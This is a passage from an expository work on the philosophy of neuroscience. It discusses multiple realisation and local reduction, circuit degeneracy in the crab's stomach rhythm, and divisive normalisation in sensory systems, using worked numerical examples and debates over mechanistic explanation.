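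Shapiro draws the opposite lesson from the same example, arguing that if unrelated animals keep evolving lateral inhibition, there may be very few ways to build a good visual system. Weiskopf answers that this constrains organisation, and that different parts can satisfy the constraint. Although the neurons that detect coincidences don't help Shapiro's case about the map, they support him better than the eyes do, because birds and mammals share the type of ion channel as well as the organisation.

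### Lewis, Kim and temperature

Even if the owl and gerbil are a case of multiple realisation, a reductionist can still defend identities that hold within a restricted domain. The philosopher David Lewis made this point in 1969 with the example of a lottery. "There is only one winning number" seems to conflict with "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61", until we add that 03 won this week and 61 won last week. Similarly, pain could be one brain state in humans and another in molluscs.

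Temperature is the usual scientific example. In a gas, it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the account has to change for solids, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, and for plasmas. A vacuum has no molecules but can still have a temperature because of the radiation in it. Philosophers nevertheless treat temperature as a textbook case of successful reduction, with a separate reduction for each kind of system.

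Jaegwon Kim developed this into a theory of local reduction, which has a separate bridge law for each type of structure instead of a single law covering all creatures. Each law has the form "if a thing has structure *S*, it is in mental state *M* if and only if it is in physical state *P*". For hearing, the bridge law for owls would refer to the map, while the one for gerbils would refer to something else.

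This seems a reasonable way to describe what neuroscientists do, but the domains may have to be very small. Kim accepted that they would probably be narrower than species. If Sierksma and Borst are right, low-frequency and high-frequency neurons in one gerbil's MSO need different accounts, although both contribute to the same judgement of direction.

Local reductions also leave some general explanations in place. Physicists have a definition of temperature that covers every kind of system in thermal equilibrium:

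1 ÷ *T* = d*S* ÷ d*E*,

where *S* here is entropy and *E* is energy, with the volume held fixed. Suppose one joule passes from a solid at 400 kelvins to a gas at 300. The solid loses about 1/400 = 0.0025 units of entropy and the gas gains about 1/300 = 0.0033, so the total rises. This explains why heat flows from the hotter to the colder, and the calculation is the same for any pair of materials. An account of gases and a separate account of solids would not show what the two have in common.

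### Can a multiply realised kind support laws?

Kim doubted that psychology could have general laws of this sort. His example was jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade tested was jadeite, the results are no guide to nephrite. Kim thought psychology faces a dilemma. If the physical realisers of a mental kind are too different, findings about some will not extend to the rest, and the kind will not support laws. If they are similar enough for findings to extend, there is little reason left to deny that the kind reduces to a physical one.

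Shapiro raised a closely related problem. He argued that if two corkscrews work in different ways, they belong to different kinds, so no single kind has two realisers. If they work in the same way, they count as only one realiser. Weiskopf replies that things can work differently and still share many regularities that are not true by definition, so we have to decide case by case whether they form a useful kind.

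Some regularities about locating sounds by timing hold in both birds and mammals. Delaying the sound in one earphone changes where owls and humans hear it. A pure tone is ambiguous, because a delay of one full cycle brings the two ears' signals back into step. At 5,000 hertz a cycle lasts 0.2 milliseconds, so a neuron that fires most when the right ear leads by 0.1 milliseconds will fire just as much when the left ear leads by 0.1 milliseconds. An owl has to combine several frequencies to tell the two cases apart.

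Kim could answer that these regularities hold only because both animals use coincidence detection, so their mechanisms are not very different. That is true of the ambiguous tones, but it weakens the dilemma, because two mechanisms can be alike in the respects that support one generalisation and unlike in those that matter to another. The two minerals called jade, for example, are both hard, so anything that follows from their shared hardness will apply to both, but anything that depends on their chemistry may not.

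A researcher who understands the owl can therefore take some explanations to the gerbil but not others.

| Explanation in the owl | Does it apply to the gerbil? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds from one side reach the far ear late | Yes, with a smaller head in the equation | It depends only on acoustics |
| Neurons respond to the delay by detecting coincidences | Yes | Both brainstems contain such neurons |
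| Fast potassium channels make this precise | Yes | Both use channels that open at low voltages |
| Orderly axon delays set each neuron's best ITD | Only in part | Travel time matters, but not in an orderly map, and inhibition may contribute |
| The most active place in a map gives the direction | Apparently not | Mammals have no convincing map, and many gerbil neurons never reach their peak |

### What is left of Putnam's and Fodor's conclusions

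If finding direction from ITDs counts as psychological, owls and gerbils probably give Putnam the one counterexample he needed, a psychological capacity that is not identical to any one kind of neural circuit. But the capacity is very narrow, and the brainstem does most of the processing within a few milliseconds. Cao doubts that anything very unlike a brain could have a whole human mind, but is more open to multiple realisation for narrow capacities under restricted conditions. The sound case does not make Putnam's claim about pain and hunger "overwhelmingly probable", because those states affect attention, learning, hormones and much else, so an alternative mechanism would have to meet many more requirements.

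Many philosophers reach the stronger conclusion in another way. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, suggest that the argument remains popular because people think of the mind as a computer program, which can run on many machines. They object that a process isn't a computation just because it can be described as a function. Digestion can be described as a function from undigested food to digested food, but nobody concludes that the stomach is a computer. They also deny that if brains compute, their computations must be multiply realised. This seems right. The equation for ITDs is the same for every animal, but researchers had to record from owls, guinea pigs and gerbils to find out whether their circuits were also the same.

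Fodor's conclusion holds up better in its modest form. No single bridge law can equate this capacity with one circuit in both animals, so the strict reduction he attacked fails here, although Lewis's and Kim's restricted reductions are still available. A psychologist of hearing still can't ignore neurons, because someone who knew only the equation would have no reason to expect that a long sound on the right makes the next one seem further to the left.

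## The crab's stomach rhythm: many settings, one output

Circuits differ even among crabs of a single species, not only between animals as distantly related as barn owls and gerbils, whose ancestors diverged hundreds of millions of years ago. The best-studied example is in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers can recognise the same neurons in every animal, which is almost never possible in a mammal's brain. They can also remove the ganglion and record from it in a dish of salt water, where it keeps producing its rhythms.

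### A rhythm in three phases

The faster of the ganglion's two rhythms moves the pylorus, a part of the stomach. In each cycle, the two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons fire a burst first, followed by the single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and then several pyloric (PY) neurons. In lobsters, a cycle takes about 1.5 seconds.

The pacemaker is the anterior burster (AB), a neuron that fires bursts without any rhythmic input. Electrical connections make the two PD neurons fire along with it. While these three cells are active, they inhibit LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, LP and PY rebound, firing bursts until the pacemaker silences them again.

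LP fires before PY partly because it rebounds faster and partly because the synaptic inhibition it receives fades sooner. Inhibition from AB fades quickly and inhibition from PD fades slowly. LP receives mostly the fast kind, while PY receives mostly the slow kind.

This account describes the parts, what they do and how they are organised, but it contains no numbers, so it doesn't specify how strong each synapse and current has to be.

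### Twenty million model circuits

Neuroscientists often assume that a circuit works only if such quantities are close to their correct values. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested this by simulating every combination of a limited set of parts. Their circuit had one model neuron for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for PY. Each used Hodgkin-Huxley-type equations with eight conductances. From a database of almost 1.7 million model neurons, they chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like the real cells in isolation.

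Seven inhibitory synapses connected the three neurons. Each could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of conductance), and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1 nS. A synapse of 0 nS does nothing, while one of 100 nS practically fixes the receiving neuron's voltage for as long as it is active. The number of possible circuits was therefore

(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000.

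Prinz and colleagues first picked out the circuits that fired in the right order. The pacemaker's burst had to end before LP's began, and LP had to start and stop before PY did. About 4 million circuits, or 20 per cent, met these conditions. The researchers then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. They required every feature to lie within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. A cycle could last from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds, for example. This left 452,516 circuits, about one in 45 of the total.

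These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths, from 0 to 100 nS. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1 per cent of the circuits and is also weak in real animals. To apply a much stricter standard, the researchers chose one circuit with a medium cycle length and found 633 others within 10 per cent of it on all 15 features. Most synapses in that group still covered the full range.

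The strengths still matter, because a synapse that suits one set of neurons can ruin the rhythm in another. When Prinz and colleagues kept the synapses the same and swapped the neurons, or the other way round, some circuits fell silent, burst irregularly or fired PY before LP.

The proportion that passed is also a poor guide to how often a random circuit would work, since it depends on which neurons and connection strengths the researchers chose to include. Their model left out two types of neuron, as well as neuromodulators, chemicals that change how the circuit behaves in a living animal. Fewer settings might work if the circuit had to function under all of these conditions. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out how nervous systems are built. A database alone is not adequate, because the search produced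 452,516 how-possibly models and no evidence that any crab or lobster uses one of them.

### Measurements from real crabs

*Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters* (Goaillard and colleagues, 2009) reports better evidence, from recordings of the rhythm in 69 wild-caught crabs. The average cycle lasted 0.53 seconds in the fastest crab and 1.44 in the slowest. But each neuron started and stopped firing at nearly the same phase, or fraction of the cycle, in every crab, so slower crabs stretched each part of the rhythm roughly in proportion. The start of PY's burst had the most variable phase, with a standard deviation of only 5 per cent of a cycle.

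The synapses behind this rhythm varied much more. In 22 crabs, the synapse from AB to LP averaged 97 nS with a standard deviation of 32, and the synapses from PD to LP averaged 57 nS with a standard deviation of 23. If the two varied independently, their total would have a standard deviation of √(32² + 23²), or about 39 nS. The actual standard deviation was 29 nS, because crabs with strong input from AB tended to have weak input from PD (*r* = −0.46).

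LP also has an excitatory current that neuromodulators switch on. This current varied almost sixfold in size among 15 crabs and tended to be larger in crabs whose PD neurons inhibited LP more strongly (*r* = 0.56). The extra excitation may partly cancel the extra inhibition.

Measurement error cannot explain most of this variation. The two PD neurons in one crab contain similar amounts of the RNA for particular ion channels, while PD neurons from different crabs can contain very different amounts. Measurement error would have made the two neurons from one crab differ as well.

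It is harder to show that the differences compensate for one another. A synapse's strength might vary because its exact value doesn't matter, as when the synapse is already strong enough to silence its target. Correlations between currents might also be by-products of how cells make channels. Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (*Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase*, 2022) looked for such compensation in LP and found no linear correlation between the shape of its synaptic input and its voltage-gated currents. Several properties of the input did correlate with the length of the cycle and the phase at which LP began to fire. The evidence that crabs differ is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they produce the same rhythm.

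### Why an average circuit can fail

Researchers usually deal with variation by averaging, but the average of several working settings can be one that doesn't work. Suppose a circuit has two settings, *x* and *y*, and its output is right when *x* × *y* = 1. The circuit works in an animal with settings (0.5, 2) and in another with (2, 0.5). The average of these settings is (1.25, 1.25), whose product is about 1.56, so it doesn't work. The working settings lie on a curve, and the midpoint between two points on that curve is not on it. Averaging the logarithms instead gives (1, 1), which works, but only someone who already knew the shape of the curve would have a reason to do that.

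Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found the same problem in a more realistic case. They built 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances. Of these, 164 fired bursts with one spike each. A model neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

A second spike needs enough sodium conductance to start it and enough potassium conductance to bring the voltage back down after the first. A neuron therefore stops at one spike if either conductance is low. One single-spike model neuron had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), and another had 50 and 100. On a graph of one conductance against the other, the single-spike neurons form an L. Their average, with sodium at 283 and potassium at 38, lies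 outside the L, where both conductances are high enough for more spikes. Of 500 further models with conductances within about one standard deviation of the average, only 28 per cent fired single spikes.

The L-shaped pattern appears only when the sodium and potassium conductances are measured in the same cell. If they are measured in separate batches of cells, each conductance just tends to be low. This matters for real crabs because Golowasch and colleagues found that three potassium conductances in one identified neuron varied about three- to fourfold across 22 animals.

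Averaging often works, and in the same study it worked for neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst. But when it fails, the averaged model describes no animal in the sample. It may not even be a how-possibly model, because a neuron with the averaged values would not produce the behaviour the model is supposed to explain.

### Heat and acid

Animals with different settings may look alike until something disturbs them. If a disturbance adds 0.5 to *x* in the example above, output doubles to 2 in the animal at (0.5, 2) but rises only to 1.25 in the animal at (2, 0.5).

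Warming is a good way to disturb a crab's circuit because it speeds up every process in a neuron, but by different amounts. Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, kept crabs at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks and then warmed their ganglia in steps. Between 7 and 23°C, the rhythm became about four times as fast, but its phases hardly changed, and the results were very similar across crabs.

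Above 23°C, some ganglia kept a regular rhythm, even at 31°C, while others became irregular or "crashed", at temperatures that differed from one animal to the next. In one crab, spikes began to go missing at 23°C, the LP neuron stopped firing for stretches at 27°C, and the whole rhythm stopped at 31°C. The rhythms came back when the ganglia cooled. Crabs that had lived in cold water had less regular rhythms at high temperatures than those from warm water, so an animal's history also affects how its rhythm responds to heat.

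Changes in acidity had a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, tested 15 stomatogastric ganglia. The rhythms generally survived from pH 6.1 to pH 8.8, a 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. At more extreme values, the rhythms failed in different ways. Two ganglia had weak or silent rhythms at pH 5.5, but at pH 10.4 one of them had a slow, weak rhythm while the other's was still strong.

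The two stresses also interact. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warmed ganglia in normal, acid and alkaline solutions. The rhythms looked much the same in all three until they were close to crashing, but they crashed at lower temperatures in the acid and alkaline solutions.

The usual interpretation is that heat and acid expose differences in conductances that were there all along. This is plausible, but researchers inferred it from how the animals failed. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (Rinberg, Taylor and Marder, 2013) provides some support. Its model neurons behaved almost identically at 11°C but very differently when hot. They crashed in two distinct ways, both similar to crashes in real ganglia, and a neuron's exact conductances at 11°C determined which.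 This shows that hidden differences *could* produce the range of failures. A direct test would measure several conductances in a ganglion and use them to predict how it will fail.

Recent work has begun to show which differences matter most. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (April 2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, created 100 model circuits with different settings but similar rhythms, then altered those settings. The rhythms were more robust to changes in synapses than to changes in the neurons' own conductances. This fits the 2004 search, in which most synapses could have almost any strength. *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network* describes a way to estimate a rhythm's stability from small irregularities in its normal activity, so testing stability may not always require extreme conditions.

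### Is degeneracy multiple realisation?

Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different elements yield the same output, as when different antibodies bind to the same molecule. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, argues that this gives neuroscientists their own version of multiple realisation, which they can test without speculating about Martians or robots.

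Figdor's main examples are areas of the human cortex. Cathy Price and Karl Friston studied patients with brain damage who could still do tasks such as naming pictures as well as healthy people can. These patients had damage in areas that are active when healthy people do the tasks, and scans showed that they used entirely different areas. On Figdor's account, a function is degenerate if different structures can support it in different individuals, or in one individual at the same time or at different times. Neuroscientists seriously propose that some functions are degenerate, so she rejects Bechtel and Mundale's claim that neuroscientists' methods assume the opposite.

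Figdor mentions a test from Shapiro for multiple realisation, which is whether two systems differ in properties that affect how they contribute to the capacity. By this test, crabs with different conductances also seem to count, because changing one conductance while leaving the rest alone can alter or abolish the rhythm.

The obvious reply is that the crabs have one mechanism with different settings. Every crab has the same types of neuron, and LP and PY rebound from inhibition in the same order. The differences in strength look like the ordinary variation within a kind that Polger and Shapiro do not count as multiple realisation. Figdor also does not count every case of degeneracy as multiple realisation. Two duplicate brain areas would not qualify, just as a pair of kidneys would not, and she describes a conservative policy that would count only differences between whole areas or networks.

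Two crabs can also share a mechanism even if their stomach rhythms break down at different temperatures. Similarly, if the slide of a slide rule slips by a millimetre, the error is about twice as large on a rule half as long. The errors differ because the rules differ in one setting, their length, but both rules still multiply by adding logarithms.

The reply works less well for some of the model circuits. The 2004 search included synapses with a strength of zero, which are missing connections. If one circuit relies heavily on a synapse that another lacks, the two differ in organisation as well as in settings. No sharp line separates the two kinds of difference, but the variation measured in real crabs so far seems to be mostly in settings. In that case, degeneracy is a broader category than multiple realisation, and the crab's stomach rhythm is an example of degeneracy but probably not of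 multiple realisation.

Fodor and Kim worried that findings about one physical realiser would not carry over to others. Findings can also fail to carry over between animals that share a single mechanism. A researcher who has measured every conductance in one crab still cannot tell at what temperature the next crab's rhythm will break down.

### One animal, a region or a regulator

One candidate explanation of the rhythm is the set of values in a particular animal. These would explain why this crab has a cycle of 0.9 seconds, or why its rhythm crashes at 27°C rather than 31°C. But they would not show which values another crab has to share, and a model fitted perfectly to one animal may be wrong about another.

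Another candidate is the whole region of settings that work. In the example with two settings, this is the curve *x* × *y* = 1. Starting from (1, 1), moving in the direction of the curve to (1.1, 0.9) changes the output by only 1 per cent, but moving across it to (1.1, 1.1) changes the output by 21 per cent. *Optimization and variability can coexist*, published since the start of 2025, applies this kind of analysis to a model of the crab's circuit with 20 settings. The rhythm is extremely sensitive to some combinations of settings and almost insensitive to others. Its sensitivities to the rest are spread fairly evenly between these extremes on a logarithmic scale.

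A map of the region answers more of Woodward's what-if questions than one animal's values do. It shows how far a conductance could change before the rhythm failed, and which other change would rescue it. It also explains why crabs can differ so much and still digest their food. It therefore better explains how crabs in general produce the rhythm, provided that it comes with the account of the pacemaker and the rebounding neurons. Without that account, it would be only a phenomenological model.

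However, the region does not explain how an animal gets into it or stays there. Crabs live for years and replace their ion channels many times, so something must keep the new settings in balance. Suppose a cell adjusts *y* according to

d*y*/d*t* = *k*(1 − *xy*),

where *k* is a positive constant. If the output is too low, *y* increases, and if it is too high, *y* decreases. An animal in which *x* is 0.5 will end up with a *y* of 2, and one in which *x* is 2 will end up with 0.5. The cell needs no target for *y* itself, only for the output. A rule like this would produce both the variation between animals and the correlations that researchers find among their settings.

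According to *Optimization and variability can coexist*, it is well established that a neuron's electrical activity feeds back on its number of channels. There is also evidence that the pyloric circuit as a whole is regulated. Cutting off its neuromodulators disrupts the rhythm, but over time the rhythm returns without them. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal of neuromodulators* reports that the circuit also regains its resistance to disturbance, which the researchers tested by changing the temperature.

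It is less clear what the animal regulates. Prinz and colleagues suggested that it might regulate the performance of the whole network rather than the activity of each cell. But a neuron can sense its own activity, for instance by how much calcium enters it, and has no direct way to detect whether LP is firing before PY. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* addresses this problem with simplified circuits that all fire in the same order. Although the circuits had similar timing, seven of their 15 settings varied across more than 94 per cent of the permitted range. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function* combines calcium feedback with control by neuromodulators in a five-neuron model that produces a fast and a slow rhythm. Both papers offer how-possibly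 accounts of regulation, and nobody yet knows whether rules that act on single cells are enough to maintain a crab's stomach rhythm.

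## Gain control in the visual system: one equation, many circuits

Crabs of one species produce the same stomach rhythm with different settings of one circuit. In vision and smell, circuits that differ much more than this seem to carry out the same calculation, which scales down each neuron's response according to how active its neighbours are. Neuroscientists call this divisive normalisation, and a single equation for it fits recordings from turtle eyes, monkey cortex and fly brains. Philosophers disagree about whether the equation explains anything by itself or only describes what the circuits do until someone works out how they do it.

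### Dividing by the neighbours

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described neurons in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar at one orientation, such as vertical. They suggested that each of these "simple cells" adds up signals from LGN cells whose receptive fields lie in a row. But the response levels off as the bar's contrast rises, whereas addition alone would make it double each time the contrast doubled. A horizontal bar on top of the vertical one also reduces the response, an effect known as cross-orientation suppression. Addition alone would predict no change, because the horizontal bar does not excite the neuron by itself.

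In 1992 David Heeger proposed an equation that accounts for both effects. A common form of it is

*R*ⱼ = *γD*ⱼⁿ ÷ (*σ*ⁿ + Σₖ*D*ₖⁿ).

*R*ⱼ is the response of neuron *j*, and *D*ⱼ is its drive, the weighted sum of its inputs before division. The sum in the denominator adds up the drives of a pool of neurons, including neuron *j* and neighbours with other preferred orientations. The constant *γ* sets the overall size of the responses. The constant *σ* prevents division by zero and determines how strong a stimulus must be before the response levels off. The exponent *n* exaggerates the difference between strong and weak drives and averages about 2 in V1.

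Suppose *γ* is 100 spikes per second, *σ* is 10 and *n* is 2. A striped pattern at the neuron's preferred orientation gives the neuron a drive equal to the pattern's contrast *c*, in per cent. The squared drives in the pool add up to *c*² whatever the pattern's orientation. The response is then 100*c*² ÷ (100 + *c*²). At contrasts of 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent, the neuron fires at about 50, 80, 94 and 98 spikes per second, so the first doubling of contrast adds 30 spikes per second and the last adds about 4.

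A tilted pattern might produce half the response at every contrast (25, 40, 47 and 49), so the ratio between the two orientations stays the same. This response levels off at 49 even though the neuron can fire twice as fast, so it can't be levelling off because the neuron has reached its maximum rate.

A second pattern at right angles to the first adds to the pool without driving the neuron. If the first has a contrast of 20 per cent and the second 40 per cent, adding the second reduces the response from 80 to about 19, since 100 × 400 ÷ (100 + 400 + 1,600) ≈ 19.

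The equation also implies that a stimulus can excite a neuron when shown alone but reduce the neuron's response to a better stimulus. For simplicity, suppose that *n* is 1 and that a poor stimulus drives the neuron a fifth as strongly as a good one. With each at 50 per cent contrast, the good stimulus alone gives 83 spikes per second and the poor one 17, but the two together give 55. Recordings from V1 show this switch from excitation to suppression.

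### Where the equation fits

Light levels vary about ten-billion-fold between an overcast night and a sunny day. In turtles, a cone's response to a spot of light follows the equation with *n* equal to 1 and the background light in the denominator. If *σ* is small, a spot of 2 on a background of 1 gives 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or about 0.67 of the maximum response, and a spot of 2,000 on a background of 1,000 gives the same. The cone therefore signals how bright the spot is relative to its background.

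In fruit flies, odour receptor neurons send signals to the antennal lobe. In 2010 Shawn Olsen, Vikas Bhandawat and Rachel Wilson found that an odour that does not drive a particular antennal lobe neuron still weakens that neuron's response to an odour that does. The equation fits this result well if the pool contains the activity of the other receptor neurons.

Most earlier evidence from mammals came from cats and macaques. *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* (Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean, 2023) reports recordings from awake mice, in which the strength of normalisation varied from neuron to neuron over a range similar to that in cats and macaques. There is also evidence from beyond the early visual areas, in LIP, the parietal area that researchers silenced in the moving-dots experiments. Neurons there respond less to a target worth a given amount of juice when the other targets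 are worth more.

An extended version of the equation reconciles two results about attention that had seemed to conflict. In some experiments, attending to a stimulus had the same effect as raising its contrast. In others, it increased the response by the same proportion at every contrast. Suppose attention doubles the squared drive in the example above. If it also doubles the pool, the response at 10 per cent contrast rises from 50 to 67, but the response at 80 per cent barely changes. If the pool stays the same, both responses double. The first pattern should appear when a person attends to a wide region around a small stimulus, and the second when the person attends to a small part of a large stimulus. A behavioural experiment that varied the sizes of the stimulus and the attended region confirmed this. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* extends the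 evidence to people attending to objects.

A good fit does not show that all these neurons share a purpose. When two kinds of molecule compete for the same site on an enzyme, the rate at which the enzyme processes one of them follows the same equation, with *n* equal to 1, but nobody concludes from this that the enzyme is encoding the proportions of a mixture.

### How circuits divide

The mechanism is clearest in the fly. Neurons in the antennal lobe inhibit the endings of the receptor neurons, and a drug that blocks the inhibitory transmitter GABA greatly reduces the suppression caused by a second odour. But in the retina, much of the adjustment to background light happens inside single receptor cells.

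In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini proposed that V1 neurons divide by "shunting" inhibition, which opens channels in a neuron's membrane so that current leaks out. By Ohm's law, the voltage a current produces is *V* = *I* ÷ *g*, where *g* is the membrane's conductance, so doubling the conductance halves the voltage. The change in conductance would then physically carry out the division in the equation. But when researchers blocked the main GABA receptors in V1, cross-orientation suppression and the levelling off of responses with contrast both remained.

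One alternative is that synapses weaken with use, so a synapse that carries signals about both patterns passes on less about each. This could explain suppression by a pattern inside the receptive field, but not by one outside it, whose signals arrive through other synapses. Another involves random voltage fluctuations, which help weak inputs reach the firing threshold. These fluctuations shrink as contrast rises, so the neuron becomes less responsive.

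A circuit could also divide by amplifying less. Suppose a group of neurons excites itself, so that its response *y* equals its input plus a fraction *a* of *y*. Then *y* = input ÷ (1 − *a*). Lowering *a* from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the amplification from tenfold to twofold, which divides the response by five. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (Pal, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence for this kind of mechanism and presents a model of V1 and the next visual area, V2, based on it. In a special case, the model's steady responses match the normalisation equation exactly.

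Pal and colleagues' model also produces rhythms that speed up as contrast rises, as they do in the real V1, although its parameters were not fitted to data on these rhythms. The normalisation equation has no terms for such rhythms. The model is still a how-possibly model, because other circuits might produce the same rhythms. Pal and colleagues describe normalisation as a computational-level description that various mechanisms could implement.

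V1 alone may use more than one mechanism for normalisation. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that normalisation differs between layers in timing, spatial extent and the features that affect it. According to *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization*, signals from other cortical areas widen the region of the image that contributes to the normalisation pool.

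### The 3M rule and the difference of Gaussians

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed a rule for telling when a model explains and when it only redescribes. They call it model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. A model in cognitive or systems neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if it meets two conditions:

1. The model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of whatever mechanism produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.
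2. The dependencies among those variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components, which may be quantifiable.

In *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, Kaplan (2011) gives a more graded version, in which a model explains to the extent that it meets the conditions. At least one variable must correspond to a real part, and at least one dependency must correspond to a real causal relation.

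One of their test cases is the difference-of-Gaussians model, which Robert Rodieck developed in 1965 for ganglion cells in the cat's retina. A spot of light in the centre of such a cell's receptive field excites it, and a spot in the surrounding ring inhibits it. The model reproduces this by subtracting a wide bell-shaped curve (a Gaussian) from a narrow one:

*w*(*x*) = *a* exp(−*x*² ÷ 2*p*²) − *b* exp(−*x*² ÷ 2*q*²).

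Here *w* is the effect of a spot at distance *x* from the centre, *a* and *b* are the heights of the curves, and *p* and *q* are their widths. If *a* and *p* are 1, *b* is 0.3 and *q* is 3, a spot at the centre has an effect of 0.7 and a spot 3 units away has an effect of −0.17.

In Kaplan and Craver's view, this model fits the data but does not explain why the cell has such a receptive field. It would begin to do so if researchers tied each curve to part of the circuit. For example, the narrow curve might represent excitation that reaches the ganglion cell by a direct path from the cones, and the wide one might represent inhibition from cells that connect neighbouring cones. Blocking those sideways connections should then bring *b* close to zero and leave the centre intact, a prediction that does not follow from the curves alone.

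The normalisation equation meets the same standard well in the fly, where the pool corresponds to the activity of other receptor neurons and the division corresponds to inhibition that a drug can block. In V1 the equation is closer to what Craver calls a mechanism sketch, because researchers don't yet know what carries out the division.

### Efficient coding

By 2012, Carandini and Heeger no longer expected a single mechanism to underlie the equation. They called normalisation a "canonical neural computation", a standard operation that brains apply to many problems, and suggested that it is widespread because of what it achieves. In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2013) argues that 3M wrongly excludes this kind of explanation, which she calls an efficient coding explanation. A model of this kind can explain why neurons behave as they do by showing how the behaviour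 helps them process information, whatever circuit produces it.

Neighbouring points in natural images tend to have similar brightness, so encoding every point separately is redundant, like storing a picture uncompressed rather than as a JPEG. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that early vision removes some of this redundancy. This would save energy, because neurons use a lot of it when they fire quickly.

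Normalisation removes the redundancy that comes from overall contrast. Suppose two neurons have drives of 6 and 3, and the pool's total is 60. In a patch of image with ten times the contrast, these become 60, 30 and 600. The two drives rise together, so a large drive in one neuron makes a large drive in the other more likely. Dividing each drive by the pool's total (ignoring *σ*) gives responses of 0.1 and 0.05 in both patches. In 2001, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli used simulations to show that normalisation can remove such correlations among neurons in early vision and hearing. Olsen and colleagues obtained a similar result in a simulation of the fly in which each neuron was represented by a single number.

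Chirimuuta's most direct challenge to 3M is the Gabor model of simple cells, which describes their receptive fields as a wave that fades out under a bell-shaped curve. None of the model's parameters stands for a part of a neuron or circuit. Yet in 1985 John Daugman pointed out that this shape is good for measuring both a striped pattern's position and the spacing of its stripes. A narrow receptive field locates the pattern well but covers too few stripes to measure their spacing, and a wide one has the opposite problem. The Gabor shape minimises the product of the two uncertainties.

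With this explanation we can answer what-if questions, as Woodward requires. For example, if V1 did not need to measure spacing, its receptive fields should have a shape that minimises uncertainty about position alone. In 2001 Martin Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli found that the best way to remove redundancy depends on the statistics of the images, and that the visual system's strategy can change quickly as neurons adapt. Chirimuuta therefore counts efficient coding explanations as causal but not mechanistic, and compares them with the biologist Ernst Mayr's "ultimate" explanations, which cite the evolutionary history behind a trait.

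A calculation's usefulness may not explain why the brain performs it. Chirimuuta assumes that some process of evolution, development or adaptation favours efficient codes, but does not include that process in the explanation. Normalisation also has many possible benefits. It could reduce redundancy, preserve a neuron's preference for one orientation at every contrast, or keep a network stable. *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, a 2025 study, adds that normalisation would let very simple decision rules perform almost as well as the best possible ones.

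If normalisation exists to reduce redundancy, the pool should give most weight to neurons that tend to be active together when an animal looks at natural scenes. If it exists only to keep the network stable, there is no obvious reason for such weighting. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* reports a model fitted to the responses of macaque V1 neurons to natural images. In the model, features inside the receptive field were divided mainly by features with similar orientations, whereas textbooks had described a pool that treats all orientations alike. Since similar orientations often occur together in natural scenes, this result gives some support to the redundancy explanation.

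### Why different neurons fire alike

Lauren Ross argues against 3M on different grounds, using the way neurons start firing. In 1948 Hodgkin injected current into single nerve fibres from crabs and sorted them into three classes. Class I neurons start firing at a very low rate and speed up smoothly as the current increases. Class II neurons start abruptly at a higher rate, and class III neurons cannot keep firing.

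Researchers have since found class I neurons in rats and crustaceans, and most neurons in the mammalian cortex seem to belong to this class. Their molecules vary enormously. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen kinds of ion channel. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, asks why such different cells all behave in the same way. Ross's answer has three steps:

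1. Take a detailed model of each neuron and simplify it, for instance by assuming that very fast variables reach their final values at once.
2. In each simplified model of a class I neuron, examine what happens as the current increases. The resting state and the threshold for firing move together and cancel out, leaving a loop that the neuron's state goes round again and again.
3. Apply a theorem that Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved in 1986, which shows that a change of variables turns every model with this kind of transition into the same "canonical" equation.

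The canonical equation is

d*θ*/d*t* = (1 − cos *θ*) + (1 + cos *θ*)*r*.

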